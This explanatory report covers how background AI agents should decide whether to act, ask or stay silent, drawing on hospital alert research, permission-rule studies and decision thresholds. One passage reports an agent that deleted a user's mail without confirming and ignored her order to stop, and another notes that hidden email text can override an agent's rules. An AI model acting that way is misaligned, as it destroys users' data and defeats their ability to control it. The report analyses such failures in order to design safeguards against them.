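# Designing escalation and interruption policies for background agents acting on a user's behalf

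## What background agents do, and what hospitals know about interrupting people

A background agent is an AI system that keeps working on a person's behalf while the person is not watching. A chatbot, by contrast, stops once it has answered a question. Ortutay (2026) writes in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that a chatbot helps draft a reply to an email, while an agent can in theory read the incoming message, work out what its owner would want to say and send the answer. If the agent also runs in the background, the owner may be asleep or in a meeting when it does this.

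That creates a problem that chatbots do not have. Whenever something changes in the owner's accounts, the agent must decide whether to handle it alone, raise it with the owner, hold it for later or ignore it. The agent's escalation policy is the set of rules for making that choice. Interrupting too often uses up the owner's attention, which the policy depends on, while interrupting too rarely lets mistakes go unnoticed.

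### Dots and Muse

Two large companies launched consumer agents of this kind in September 2026. Meta's Muse came first, on September 8, for adults in the United States. It runs on a virtual machine, a private computer on Meta's servers, with its own browser. The user chooses which services to connect, and the options include email, calendar and health information (Albergotti, 2026, *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*). According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent keeps working after the user closes the app and comes back "when something changes or when it needs approval". The user can talk to it in the Muse app or in WhatsApp. Muse also makes unrequested suggestions, such as a menu for a dinner party, and can act on a detail the user mentioned only once.

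OpenAI followed on September 29 with dots, which it offers inside ChatGPT. Each dot has a cloud computer and a browser, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI says dots do "proactive research" between conversations, using read-only tools to read through the connected apps and look for ways to help (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). These tools let a dot look at an inbox without changing anything there. Dots can also run scheduled checks (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*). Permissions set by the user determine what a dot may do beyond reading.

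A dot reaches its user through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. In late October OpenAI added text messages, at first as a trial for some American subscribers, and it promises in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) that the dot will text proactively "with updates that may be relevant for you". On December 2 the company opened dots to its cheaper Plus plan. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives OpenAI's own examples of successful household use, which include catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill, and noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, then starting a refund request once the user approves. There is little independent testimony, but in *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) describes switching a dot on, giving it no further instructions and soon receiving notifications about things it had noticed. Ortiz, until then a sceptic about agents,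 found them impressive. One reporter's first weeks with a product are weak evidence of how users will feel about these messages after a year.

*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026), by two researchers at Google Labs, sorts coding agents, which change software on a programmer's behalf, into three types that also apply to other background agents. It defines autonomy as the ability to act without supervision, and proactivity as determining whether and when to act without a prompt. A reactive agent runs only on request. A scheduled agent runs at set times or when a chosen event occurs, and may filter or rank what it finds. A situation-aware agent watches events continuously, weighs the expected benefit of each message against the disruption it would cause, counts silence as an option and adjusts to how the person responds. From public material on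 five coding agents, Bui and Evangelopoulos classified most as scheduled. They found no documentation that any of the five gave meaningful weight to disruption or made an explicit choice to stay silent.

Dots and Muse seem to fall between scheduled and situation-aware agents, since they check for information without being prompted and learn about their users. It is less clear how they decide whether to interrupt. 9to5Mac reports that monitoring tasks in ChatGPT notify users only when there is "something worth reporting", so a task can run without sending a notification. But OpenAI uses both that phrase and "may be relevant", which is a much lower standard for sending an update.

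### One person's agent and its possible responses

The example used throughout is an agent that manages one person's mail, bills, appointments, repeat prescriptions (medicines a pharmacy resupplies on a single authorization from a doctor) and smartwatch readings. It can read and send email, pay from a bank account, change the calendar, order from the pharmacy and see the heart rate and rhythm the watch records. The user has a job, no medical training and no wish to supervise software all day. The example is invented but close to what existing products can do. Over a few weeks in September and October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT can connect to iCloud mail and calendars, financial accounts and personal health data.

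On an ordinary day this agent meets dozens of events, nearly all of them trivial. It has eight possible responses to each.

| Response | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Takes no step and sends nothing | A shop emails its weekly offers. |
| Log | Records the event where the user can look it up | The resting pulse is two beats higher than last week. |
| Add to a digest | Saves the item for the next scheduled summary | The water company announces new prices for next quarter. |
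| Notify | Sends a message now and expects no answer | The clinic moves tomorrow's appointment from 3 p.m. to 9 a.m. |
| Ask | Holds an action back until the user says yes or no | The electricity bill is double the usual amount, and payment is due on Friday. |
| Act and report | Does the task, then tells the user | The blood pressure tablets run out in six days, so the agent reorders them. |
| Refuse | Declines to do something and gives the reason | An email instructs the agent to forward bank statements to a stranger. |
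| Turn to someone else | Contacts a person other than the user | The watch registers a hard fall, the user does not respond, and the agent calls the emergency contact. |

Most of these exist in products already. Muse keeps an audit trail, which is a log. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) presented an early digest, a set of personalized updates that ChatGPT researched from the user's chats, feedback and calendar. The invoice that Reynar describes is an example of asking. A tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. Bui and Evangelopoulos would class the preparation as "draft", which they list as a separate action. This report treats it as part of a well-prepared question, since the user still has to approve. ChatGPT's trusted contact feature is an example of turning to someone else. OpenAI can notify a person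 the user has chosen that the user may have discussed suicide in a way that raises a serious safety concern, without sharing the conversation.

The table doesn't list waiting because waiting affects when the agent acts and can apply to any row. For example, the agent can hold a notification until a meeting ends or put off a payment until the day before it is due.

The responses differ in what they demand of the user and in how they fail. A wrong notification takes the user a glance to check. A wrong silence takes none of the user's time when it happens and may never be discovered, which makes it the hardest error to learn from. Asking the user a question, which later sections call an approval request, stops the work. According to OpenAI's help page on connected apps, a task pauses until the user has reviewed the action. An unanswered question therefore has the same effect as a no, even if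 the user would have said yes.

### Why look at hospitals

Consumer agents are a few months old, so nobody has long-run data on how people live with them. Since the 1970s, though, hospitals have had computers that interrupt people about risks. When a doctor enters a prescription, the ordering software checks it against the patient's other medicines and allergies and may show a warning. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's pulse or oxygen level leaves its set range. Other programs scan records for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and page a nurse if they find any. Some devices act without asking anyone. An implanted defibrillator, for example, delivers a shock when it detects a dangerous heart rhythm.

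The records these systems keep matter more than their age. The ordering software stores each warning and what the doctor did next, and the patient's chart shows what happened afterwards. Researchers can count dismissed warnings, have experts judge whether the dismissals were right, and run trials in which some wards get a new design and others keep the old one. Much of what they have found is discouraging. For example, clinicians in many hospitals dismiss most of the drug warnings they see. Still, this research is the largest body of evidence on when to interrupt someone, which a background agent also has to decide, and it provides a vocabulary for discussing the problem.

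An *alert* is an unrequested message meant to change what the recipient does next. For example, when a doctor orders the antibiotic clarithromycin for a patient who takes simvastatin for cholesterol, the doctor sees a warning that the combination can damage muscle. An answer to a question is not an alert.

An *override* means dismissing an alert or proceeding against it, as when the doctor prescribes the clarithromycin anyway. Researchers call an override appropriate if expert reviewers judge it correct. This one is appropriate if the doctor has told the patient to stop the simvastatin until the course is finished, but not if the doctor dismissed the alert unread and the patient keeps taking both drugs. Both cases add the same amount to the override count, so a high count alone doesn't show whether doctors are careless or warnings are useless.

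*Alert fatigue* is a decline in a person's response to alerts that deserve a response, after exposure to too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. For example, a nurse who has spent the night answering false alarms from loose electrodes goes more slowly to a patient whose oxygen really is falling. Someone who learns to ignore worthless alerts but still responds to important ones has adapted sensibly and does not have alert fatigue.

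*Automation bias* is the opposite failing, relying too much on the machine. It takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a doctor orders a dose that the software calculated from an outdated body weight. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the software has no entry for a herbal remedy, so it shows no warning, and the doctor assumes the combination is safe. The user in our example can make both errors, by approving a payment to a fraudster because the agent had prepared it, or by missing an insurance renewal because the agent never mentioned it.

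A person can experience both fatigue and automation bias, and approval requests bring out both. When a tired doctor dismisses a warning or a tired user taps "yes" on a request, the response that takes the least effort also lets the risky prescription or payment go ahead.

Three more terms describe the alerting system rather than the person who reads its alerts. In an invented example, 1,000 people wear a watch that checks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, and 20 of them have it. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the system flags. If the watch alerts 18 of the 20, its sensitivity is 90 percent. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the system does not flag. If the watch sends no alert to 931 of the other 980, its specificity is 95 percent, and the remaining 49 receive false alerts. *Positive predictive value*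 is the share of alerts that are correct. Here, 18 of the 67 alerts are correct, or 27 percent.

The person who receives an alert experiences only the last of these numbers, and it depends on how common the condition is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If 10,000 younger people wear the same watch and 20 of them again have the condition, it still finds 18 of the 20 but now sends false alerts to 499 others. Its positive predictive value drops to about 3.5 percent, even though the watch itself hasn't changed. Background agents mostly work in similar conditions. Nearly every bill is correct and nearly every odd pulse reading is harmless, so even an accurate detector will produce mainly false alarms if it reports everything it finds.

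### Where the comparison is weak

Clinicians have years of training and answer for their decisions to employers, licensing bodies and courts. A cardiologist who gets an alert about an irregular rhythm has seen hundreds of them and knows roughly how they turn out, while the smartwatch user gets one, about their own heart. The user is less able to judge the alert, but has far fewer to deal with and a strong reason to care, so it isn't clear whether users will handle alerts better or worse than clinicians do. A hospital's override rate is therefore a poor guide to how the user of a personal agent will respond. The mechanisms behind the rate, such as the effect of many false alarms on the response to a true one, are more likely to apply.

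The setting differs too. A drug warning concerns the prescription the doctor is writing, whereas a background agent interrupts the user during something unrelated, so the user has to recall the matter before judging it. Hospitals also have pharmacists and nurses who may catch what the doctor missed, and committees that can switch off a bad alert. At home there is usually nobody else to catch a mistake, and the company's default settings apply unless the user changes them. OpenAI treats healthcare and home use differently in one respect, which is that tasks triggered by events in connected apps are off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, according to OpenAI's help page.

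The most important difference is who checks whom. Most clinical alerts are advisory. The software flags a possible problem with a doctor's decision, and the decision stands if the doctor ignores the alert. An approval request reverses the roles, because the agent proposes the action and the user has to spot any problem with it, often without having seen the email or bill that led to it. When the agent acts first and reports afterwards, a payment, for example, has already left the account by the time the user reads about it. That case is closer to defibrillators and other devices that act on their own, although a defibrillator does one thing, under conditions a doctor has programmed, while an agent with access to a mailbox can do thousands.

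## Deciding what the agent may do without asking

An agent with access to a user's mailbox, bank account and pharmacy account can take too many different actions for the user to rule on each one. The user can instead sort actions into types beforehand and give each type one of three rules. Under *allow*, the agent acts and reports afterwards if there is anything worth reporting. Under *ask*, it prepares the action and waits for the user's approval. Under *never*, only the user may take the action.

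### Rating the actions

The company or user writing the policy should start by listing what the agent's access allows it to do, rather than what they expect it to do. A mail connection that lets the agent file a newsletter often also lets it delete ten years of correspondence. Broad entries need splitting because one rule won't suit everything they cover. "Pay bills", for example, includes both the usual payment to the electricity company and an invoice from a firm the user has never heard of.

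Each entry then gets four ratings, beginning with the harm a mistake could do, which can differ greatly between similar errands. When OpenAI tested Operator, its first browser agent, on 100 sample tasks, it found consequential mistakes in 13 percent of them, according to Sherwood News. Operator ordered the wrong food in one case and set the wrong date for a medication reminder in another. OpenAI later cut the error rate by about 90 percent, and current agents are far more capable, but a wrong medication date is still more harmful than a wrong food order.

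The second rating is reversibility, which depends on whether the user can undo the action, how much money or effort that would take, and whether they would notice the mistake in time. The third rating is the effect on other people, who may read a message, give away an appointment slot or start work before anyone corrects the error.

The last rating is how clearly the user has authorized the action. They may have asked for it outright, asked for something that plainly requires it, or done neither. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* distinguishes finding a better deal on an internet bill from signing the user up with the new provider, and a request for the first does not authorize the second. Vague requests make authorization harder to rate, which is one reason to follow OpenAI's advice to ChatGPT agent users to avoid prompts like "Check my email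 and handle everything."

The ratings determine whether the rule for an action is "never", "allow" or "ask". The rule is "never" if a mistake could do serious harm that nobody could undo in time. It is "allow" if the authority is clear, the possible harm is small or easy to undo, and other people get nothing they wouldn't expect. Everything else starts as "ask", as does any action missing from the list. Low harm does not make up for missing authority, because the user may object even to a harmless action.

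Here is the result for ten actions of the agent in our example.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the user undo it? | Other people | Authority | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a shop's newsletter to the trash | Trivial | Yes, for some weeks | None | Clear | Allow |
| Enter a confirmed appointment in the calendar | Small | Yes | None | Clear | Allow |
| Reorder blood pressure tablets at the same dose | Small: a spare box | Until the pharmacy sends them | Routine work for the pharmacy | Clear | Allow |
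| Pay the electricity bill at about the usual amount | Small | Usually, through a refund | Supplier expects it | Clear | Allow |
| Pay the same bill at double the amount | Moderate | Slowly | Supplier | Doubtful | Ask |
| Move a clinic appointment | Moderate: perhaps weeks of waiting | Only while the old slot is free | Clinic, other patients | Implied | Ask |
| Email watch readings to the clinic | Moderate: private data, perhaps needless tests | No | Staff have to read them | None yet | Ask |
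| Send money to a new payee | Large | Often not | Recipient | None | Never |
| Permanently delete old mail | Possibly large | No | Usually none | Rarely clear | Never |
| Ask the pharmacy to change a dose | Large | Not once the user has taken it | Doctor, pharmacist | None | Never |

Some of these choices are debatable. A user whose account is often nearly empty might want the agent to ask before every payment, because even the usual bill could cause an overdraft. The agent may order the tablets without asking partly because, if it asked and nobody answered, the user could go a week without the medicine, which is a much bigger problem than having a spare box. The agent could ask about the three actions under "never", but the user would then be making a serious decision with one tap, probably while busy with something else. These actions are also rare, so doing them personally takes the user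 little effort.

### Standing orders in hospitals

Medicine has long used advance permission of this kind. A standing order authorizes staff to take a defined action whenever defined conditions are met, without asking a doctor each time. *Standing orders for influenza and pneumococcal polysaccharide vaccination* (Albert, Nowalk et al., 2012) describes orders that let non-physician medical staff decide whether a patient is eligible for a vaccine and then give it.

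In a randomized trial published in 2004, Dexter and colleagues compared standing orders with physician reminders as ways to get hospital inpatients vaccinated against influenza and pneumococcal disease. The reminders were automatic pop-ups that came with a vaccine order, so the physician only had to accept it. In this report's terms, the standing orders correspond to "allow" and the reminders to "ask". The systematic review *Effectiveness of educational interventions for healthcare workers on vaccination dialogue* reports that standing orders produced a higher vaccination rate for both vaccines (p < 0.001) and attributes the difference mainly to physicians' low compliance with the pop-ups.

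This is good evidence that asking can stop useful work from getting done, even when the question is easy and the person answering is an expert. It is weaker evidence that advance permission is safe. The result shows how many patients got a vaccine, not how many got one they should not have had, and some physicians who passed over a pop-up may have had a good reason. However, reminders alone did raise vaccination rates above those of a control group in another trial in the same review, by Loo, Davis and colleagues.

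Vaccination also suits advance permission unusually well. The criteria, such as the patient's age and the date of the last dose, are narrow, and a nurse can check them from the chart. The order lists exclusions, such as a severe allergic reaction to an earlier dose, and a patient who meets one goes back to the doctor. A named clinician signs the order and is accountable for it. Nurses and pharmacists follow similar protocols for other routine decisions, such as adjusting a blood thinner dose after a lab result. In each case, the clinician has made the difficult judgments beforehand, so the person carrying out the order only has to check whether it covers the case.

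A standing order for the tablets in our example could have the same parts:

- **Action:** reorder the same tablets at the same dose from the usual pharmacy.
- **Conditions:** fewer than seven days' supply remains, the doctor's authorization is still valid and the price is under $20.
- **Exclusions:** the last order has not arrived, or the doctor or pharmacy has written about this medicine since then. In either case the agent asks.
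- **Responsibility:** the doctor remains responsible for the prescription and the user for the order. The agent reports each purchase the same day, and the permission lapses after six months unless the user renews it.

The exclusions are the most important part of the rule, because without them the agent could follow it correctly and still order a drug that the doctor had already stopped. A nurse might notice a problem the protocol missed, since the patient is in the room and can object. An agent may notice too, but the user should not count on it, so its list of exclusions probably needs to be longer than a nurse's.

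Even doctors have been slow to grant permission in advance. Albert and colleagues analysed a 2009 survey of 880 American family doctors and internists who gave vaccinations in their offices. They describe standing orders, a form of advance permission, as effective at raising vaccination rates but underused.

### What happens when users write the rules

Ordinary users seem to be reluctant too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three ways of controlling an agent with 113 American adults who didn't work in the software industry. In a session of about 11 minutes, each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, a trip to the airport and evening planning. The assistant attempted the same 18 actions for everyone. The participant's stated goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the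 airport. The other seven were overreach, which means they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, an AI model let eight actions through automatically and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these four categories and ran automatically.

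| | Approve every action (34 people) | Automated review (44 people) | User-written rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who had to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more of the seven unrequested actions got through per person. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People who wrote rules were asked about seven fewer questions each than those who approved each action,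 but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules. Completion of the required actions remained high in all three groups.

The main reason is that most of the rules only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. As a result, participants were still asked about most of the overreach actions, and they approved two thirds of those requests. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

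Some of the gap in approval rates may come from who was asked. A participant who strongly objected to an agent reading private messages could bar it with a never rule, and so would not be asked about it. But this cannot explain the overall result, because the 39.6 percent already includes everything the never rules blocked. Yan's data do not show why people who had written rules approved more. Participants sometimes went against their earlier answers: when the assistant asked, they approved 24 of 56 overreach actions of a kind they had answered "never" to before the task.

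Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything the user needed. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and 2 chose "allow". They wrote their rules before seeing the day's actions, so they could not have known that "never" would block nothing they needed, and "ask" may have seemed prudent because it kept the choice open.

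In the other categories, caution about never rules was justified. Yan reports that never rules blocked 31 overreach actions, which the user had not asked for, and 11 actions that the user's goals required. The ten never rules on private information blocked 20 of the 31 overreach actions. The six in the other categories blocked the remaining 11, along with all 11 required actions. With so few rules the numbers are only suggestive, but they illustrate how a rule like "never send anything" stops both the public post about the user's travels and the reply to the dinner host.

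The study shows that letting people write rules does not by itself protect them, and that an ask rule postpones the decision rather than safeguarding the user. Participants wrote too few rules that settle the matter in advance for the study to show that such rules fail. The study's four categories were also far broader than a hospital's standing order. "Spend money" specifies no amount, payee or exclusions, while the order for the tablets specifies all three.

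The results also call for caution because no one's real money or messages were at stake, and one short session cannot show what people do after months with an agent. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to the group that wrote rules, to increase its size. Among the 94 participants from the original random assignment, the gap with per-action approval was larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules. The three designs also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of writing rules.

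Yan suggests showing people, before they choose the "ask" setting, which actions the agent would ask them about and how often. The agent could also propose narrower rules based on repeated approvals, such as allowing messages to one recipient. Users then wouldn't need to foresee everything on the first day, though permissions could gradually widen. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

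The findings suggest that the company in our example should give the user prefilled rules instead of four empty categories. It could supply something like the table of ten actions, with amounts and exclusions already entered, and let the user change the entries they disagree with. Nobody has yet tested whether people would accept more decisive rules in that form.

### How current products divide actions

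OpenAI's products already use a mixture of these rules. The earlier ChatGPT agent asked before making a purchase or sending an email, and OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers, according to AARP. Dots can only read when they do research between conversations, as the previous section described. For sensitive steps such as changing a password or moving money, a dot hands control back to the user, according to KBY Technologies' *ChatGPT's Dots Reach Plus and the UK*. This is close to a never rule, since the dot can prepare the step but the user has to carry it out.

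Between those limits, the user can decide some of what the agent may do. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let users set their own preferences for what a dot may do, and a separate check before the dot acts. KBY Technologies gives the example of a user who lets a dot draft emails but tells it always to check with them before sending. Judging by Yan's evidence, how well that rule protects the user depends on how carefully they read the drafts.

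An agent can gain access one request at a time. Voorhees, in *OpenAI's Dots*, describes a dot that began with access only to its own computer and asked for permission when a task needed another tool. Voorhees found these requests natural and not annoying. With each request, the user also knows what the access is for when granting it. But one approval can cover many actions. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves a login with a saved password once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. An ask rule for logging in can therefore work like an allow rule for whatever the site lets a customer do afterwards, unless other rules cover those actions.

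Purchases have the most elaborate approval step. With ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, a dot can assemble an order, but the user reviews the items and total, picks a card and approves the payment with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The wallet pays with a token that stands in for the card number and keeps a record of the purchase. The cardholder keeps the usual right to dispute a charge, which makes a bad purchase easier to reverse than a bank transfer. This difference may justify letting the agent make purchases with the user's approval but leaving bank transfers to the user.

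OpenAI intends to stop asking users about every purchase. Steele reports that it expects users to delegate some purchases entirely by setting parameters "such as spending limits, purchase categories, or time periods". These standing orders would be narrower than the "spend money" rule in Yan's experiment, but users would still need to specify exclusions. For example, a $50 monthly allowance for household goods would let an agent buy a second vacuum cleaner filter while the first is still in the post.

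### Why a rule in the conversation is not a limit

All of this assumes that the agent obeys the rules. Yan opens with an incident that Fast Company reported in 2026. A safety researcher at Meta had told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking and did not stop when she told it to.

An instruction typed into a conversation is text that the model reads along with everything else. The model usually follows it, but nothing outside the model enforces it. The model may misjudge whether the instruction applies to a particular step, or lose track of it when software shortens a long conversation. An email may also contain hidden text designed to override it. If the program that connects the agent to the mailbox accepts delete commands, any of these problems can lead to deleted mail. A custom rule has the same weakness if only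 the model that plans the actions reads it.

An enforced limit sits outside the model, at a point where the command has to pass. Yan built a prototype proxy, a program that stands between an agent and its tools. It works with agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. When the agent discovers a tool, the proxy has a language model read the tool's name and description and label what it can do, such as spend, send or delete. When the agent tries to use the tool, the proxy checks the user's rules for those labels and passes the command on, blocks it or asks the user. If several rules apply, the proxy applies the strictest one. If no rule applies or the label is uncertain, it asks the user.

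Labelling is the weak point. Yan tested the prototype on 100 tools not used to develop it, many of them deliberately ambiguous or high-stakes. Its labels exactly matched those of human reviewers for 69 percent of the tools, and the main action matched for 90 percent. In a simulation of never rules for each type of action, the proxy failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the missed stops to 11 percent but raised the wrongful stops to 7 percent. The prototype also labels tools rather than individual commands, so it treats a $35 payment and a $3,500 payment alike. Yan concludes that it is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

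Simpler barriers are stronger where they exist, and the simplest is to withhold access, which works without anyone having to interpret what the agent is trying to do. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, and the first is least privilege, giving an agent no more access than its task requires. In our example, a mail connection without the right to delete permanently would enforce the rule on old mail, however the model interpreted its instructions. A separate card with a low limit would cap the loss from a mistaken payment, and a bank login that can pay only existing payees would prevent transfers to strangers.

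Some rules have no such barrier. A mail service can block all sending, but it can't easily tell a harmless reply from one that discloses the user's heart readings. In those cases, either the user or an automated reviewer separate from the agent has to judge the content, and both make mistakes.

The researcher's second problem, an agent that would not stop, needs the same treatment. Bengio and colleagues list interruptibility as a separate principle, and OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* promises that users can pause a dot at any time. A pause button is dependable only if it cuts off the agent's access directly. If it only sends the model a message asking it to stop, it has the same weakness as the instruction to confirm first.

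## Setting the threshold for acting, asking or staying silent

Allow rules and ask rules define what the agent may do, but the agent must still judge whether a particular action is worth taking or asking about at the time. The agent in our example may ask about moving a clinic appointment, but if it asks after every email in which the clinic mentions a date, most of its questions will be pointless. It has to weigh how likely the user is to want the action against how much harm a mistake would do and how much a question would disrupt the user.

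### Horvitz's rule

Decision theory offers a way to set the threshold, and *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to office software. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's test system, LookOut, ran on top of Microsoft's mail program. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule a meeting. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was moderate, LookOut asked the user whether they wanted help. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could correct before saving.

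Horvitz compares these options by expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. A simplified version needs four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the user wants the action
- *b*, the benefit if the agent takes the action and the user wants it
- *h*, the harm if the agent takes the action and the user doesn't want it
- *c*, the cost to the user of answering a question

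Staying silent counts as zero, so *b* and *h* measure how much better or worse off the user is than if the agent had done nothing. If the user answers every question correctly, the expected values are:

- acting: pb − (1 − p)h
- asking: pb − c
- staying silent: 0

Acting beats asking when pb − (1 − p)h > pb − c. The pb terms cancel, which leaves (1 − p)h < c, or **p > 1 − c/h**. Asking beats staying silent when pb − c > 0, or **p > c/b**.

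Suppose the clinic writes that an earlier appointment has come free, and the agent could accept it. The earlier slot is worth $10 to the user if they want it. If they can't make the new time, accepting costs them $100, because they lose the old slot too and wait weeks for another. Answering a question takes $2 worth of their attention. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the earlier slot, the agent should stay silent when *p* is below 0.20, ask when it is between 0.20 and 0.98, and accept without asking when it is above 0.98. At a probability of 0.50, asking gains $3 on average, while accepting without asking loses $45.

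The lower threshold depends on the benefit and the upper one on the harm, so a designer can adjust them separately. If the clinic keeps the old slot open for a day, a mistake might cost only $5, and the agent should act when *p* is at least 0.60. Making an action easy to undo can therefore reduce the number of questions more than predicting the user's wishes more accurately. If the cost of asking is high enough, asking is never the best option, and the agent should act when *p* exceeds h/(b + h), which is about 0.91 with the original numbers, and otherwise do nothing.

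Horvitz points out that the values of the outcomes change with the situation. An unwanted action is worse when the user is focused on other work, which raises the threshold for acting. Failing to take a wanted action is worse when the user is in a hurry, which lowers the threshold. LookOut's users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly.

The thresholds apply four of the paper's twelve principles: allow for uncertainty about the user's goals, consider their attention, weigh benefits against drawbacks, and ask a question to resolve important doubts. Another four limit the damage from wrong guesses: the user should be able to start or stop the service easily, a bad guess should cause little trouble, the software should do less when it is less sure, and the user should be able to refine the result. For example, when LookOut could not work out the exact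 time of a meeting, it did less and showed the relevant week. The other four principles are to automate only where it adds real value, to behave courteously, to remember recent interactions and to keep learning from the user.

Setting the threshold was easier for LookOut than it is for a background agent, because LookOut's user was at the screen and the worst outcome of a wrong guess was usually an unwanted window. A background agent's user may learn of a wrong guess only after, for example, a clinic has given their old appointment slot to someone else.

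### When users approve requests they should refuse

The calculation above assumes that the user refuses every bad request. If the user refuses only a share *q* of them, the others go ahead and do their harm, and asking is worth

pb − (1 − p)(1 − q)h − c

This is the value of asking, assuming the user still approves everything they want. With the same *b*, *h* and *c* as before, the range in which asking is best shrinks quickly as *q* falls.

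| Share of bad requests the user refuses | Asking is best when *p* is between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 and 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.60 and 0.98 |
| 60% | 0.84 and 0.97 |
| 25% | 0.91 and 0.92 |
| 13.6% | No value of *p* |

The 60 percent row roughly matches how participants in Yan's experiment performed when they had to approve every action. The 13.6 percent comes from a study discussed under "Why people approve mistakes". At that rate, asking beats acting only when *p* is below 0.85, and beats silence only when *p* is above 0.92. No probability meets both conditions, so the agent should never ask, and should instead stay silent when *p* is below about 0.91 and act when it is above.

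At a probability of 0.50, asking such a user loses about $40 on average, nearly as much as acting without asking. The approval step lets most of the harm through and also takes the user's time.

Most of the possible value depends on a check that works, so the agent should not simply act more often. At a probability of 0.92, acting gains the user $1.20 on average, while asking someone who catches every mistake gains $7.20. Asking becomes worthwhile for some values of *p* once *q* exceeds c/b + c/h, or 22 percent in this example. The designer can meet this condition by making mistakes easier to spot or the question quicker to answer. If neither is possible, the agent should leave the action to the user when *p* is below 0.91. For a payment that could do $1,000 of harm and the same $10 of good, that threshold rises to 0.99.

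### What the model leaves out

Users also sometimes fail to approve actions they want. In the vaccination trial in the previous section, many physicians did not accept an order that needed only a click. When users miss requests like this, the agent should stay silent or act without asking in more cases. If the user approves 70 percent of wanted requests and refuses all the bad ones, the agent should start asking at about 0.29 instead of 0.20 and start acting at about 0.95 instead of 0.98.

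The tenth question of the day tries the user's patience more than the first and probably gets a less careful answer, so each question affects the value of later ones. The agent may also have a less disruptive way to reduce its uncertainty. For example, before asking about the earlier appointment, it can check the calendar for a conflict.

The model treats each event separately, but a real agent often has to handle several at once. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, gives the example of an agent that notices a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and a sign that the user has not moved for hours. The work warning comes first, unless the family messages are about an injured child. Ferreira calls the choice between acting, asking, monitoring, deferring and refraining the activation problem, and proposes a theory of it but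 reports no experiments. The agent has to compare the value of each message it could send with the value of the others, as well as with the value of silence.

The thresholds apply only to actions that the rules already permit, because a high expected value does not give the agent authority it lacks. Expected value also may not show who bears the loss, as when the user gains a little convenience and another patient loses an appointment.

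An overconfident agent can cross the upper threshold and act when it should ask. If it puts the probability at 0.99 and the true figure is 0.90, it accepts the appointment and loses the user $1 on average, whereas asking would have gained $7. An agent therefore needs to distinguish 0.99 from 0.90 reliably before it can use a threshold as high as 0.98.

### Why accurate detectors mostly raise false alarms

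When a problem is rare, it is harder to be confident that an alert about it is true, as with the smartwatch alerts in the first section. Suppose 1 percent of bills contain an error, and a billing-error detector has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. Out of 10,000 bills, it flags 80 of the 100 with an error and 495 of the 9,900 correct ones, so about 14 percent of its alerts are true.

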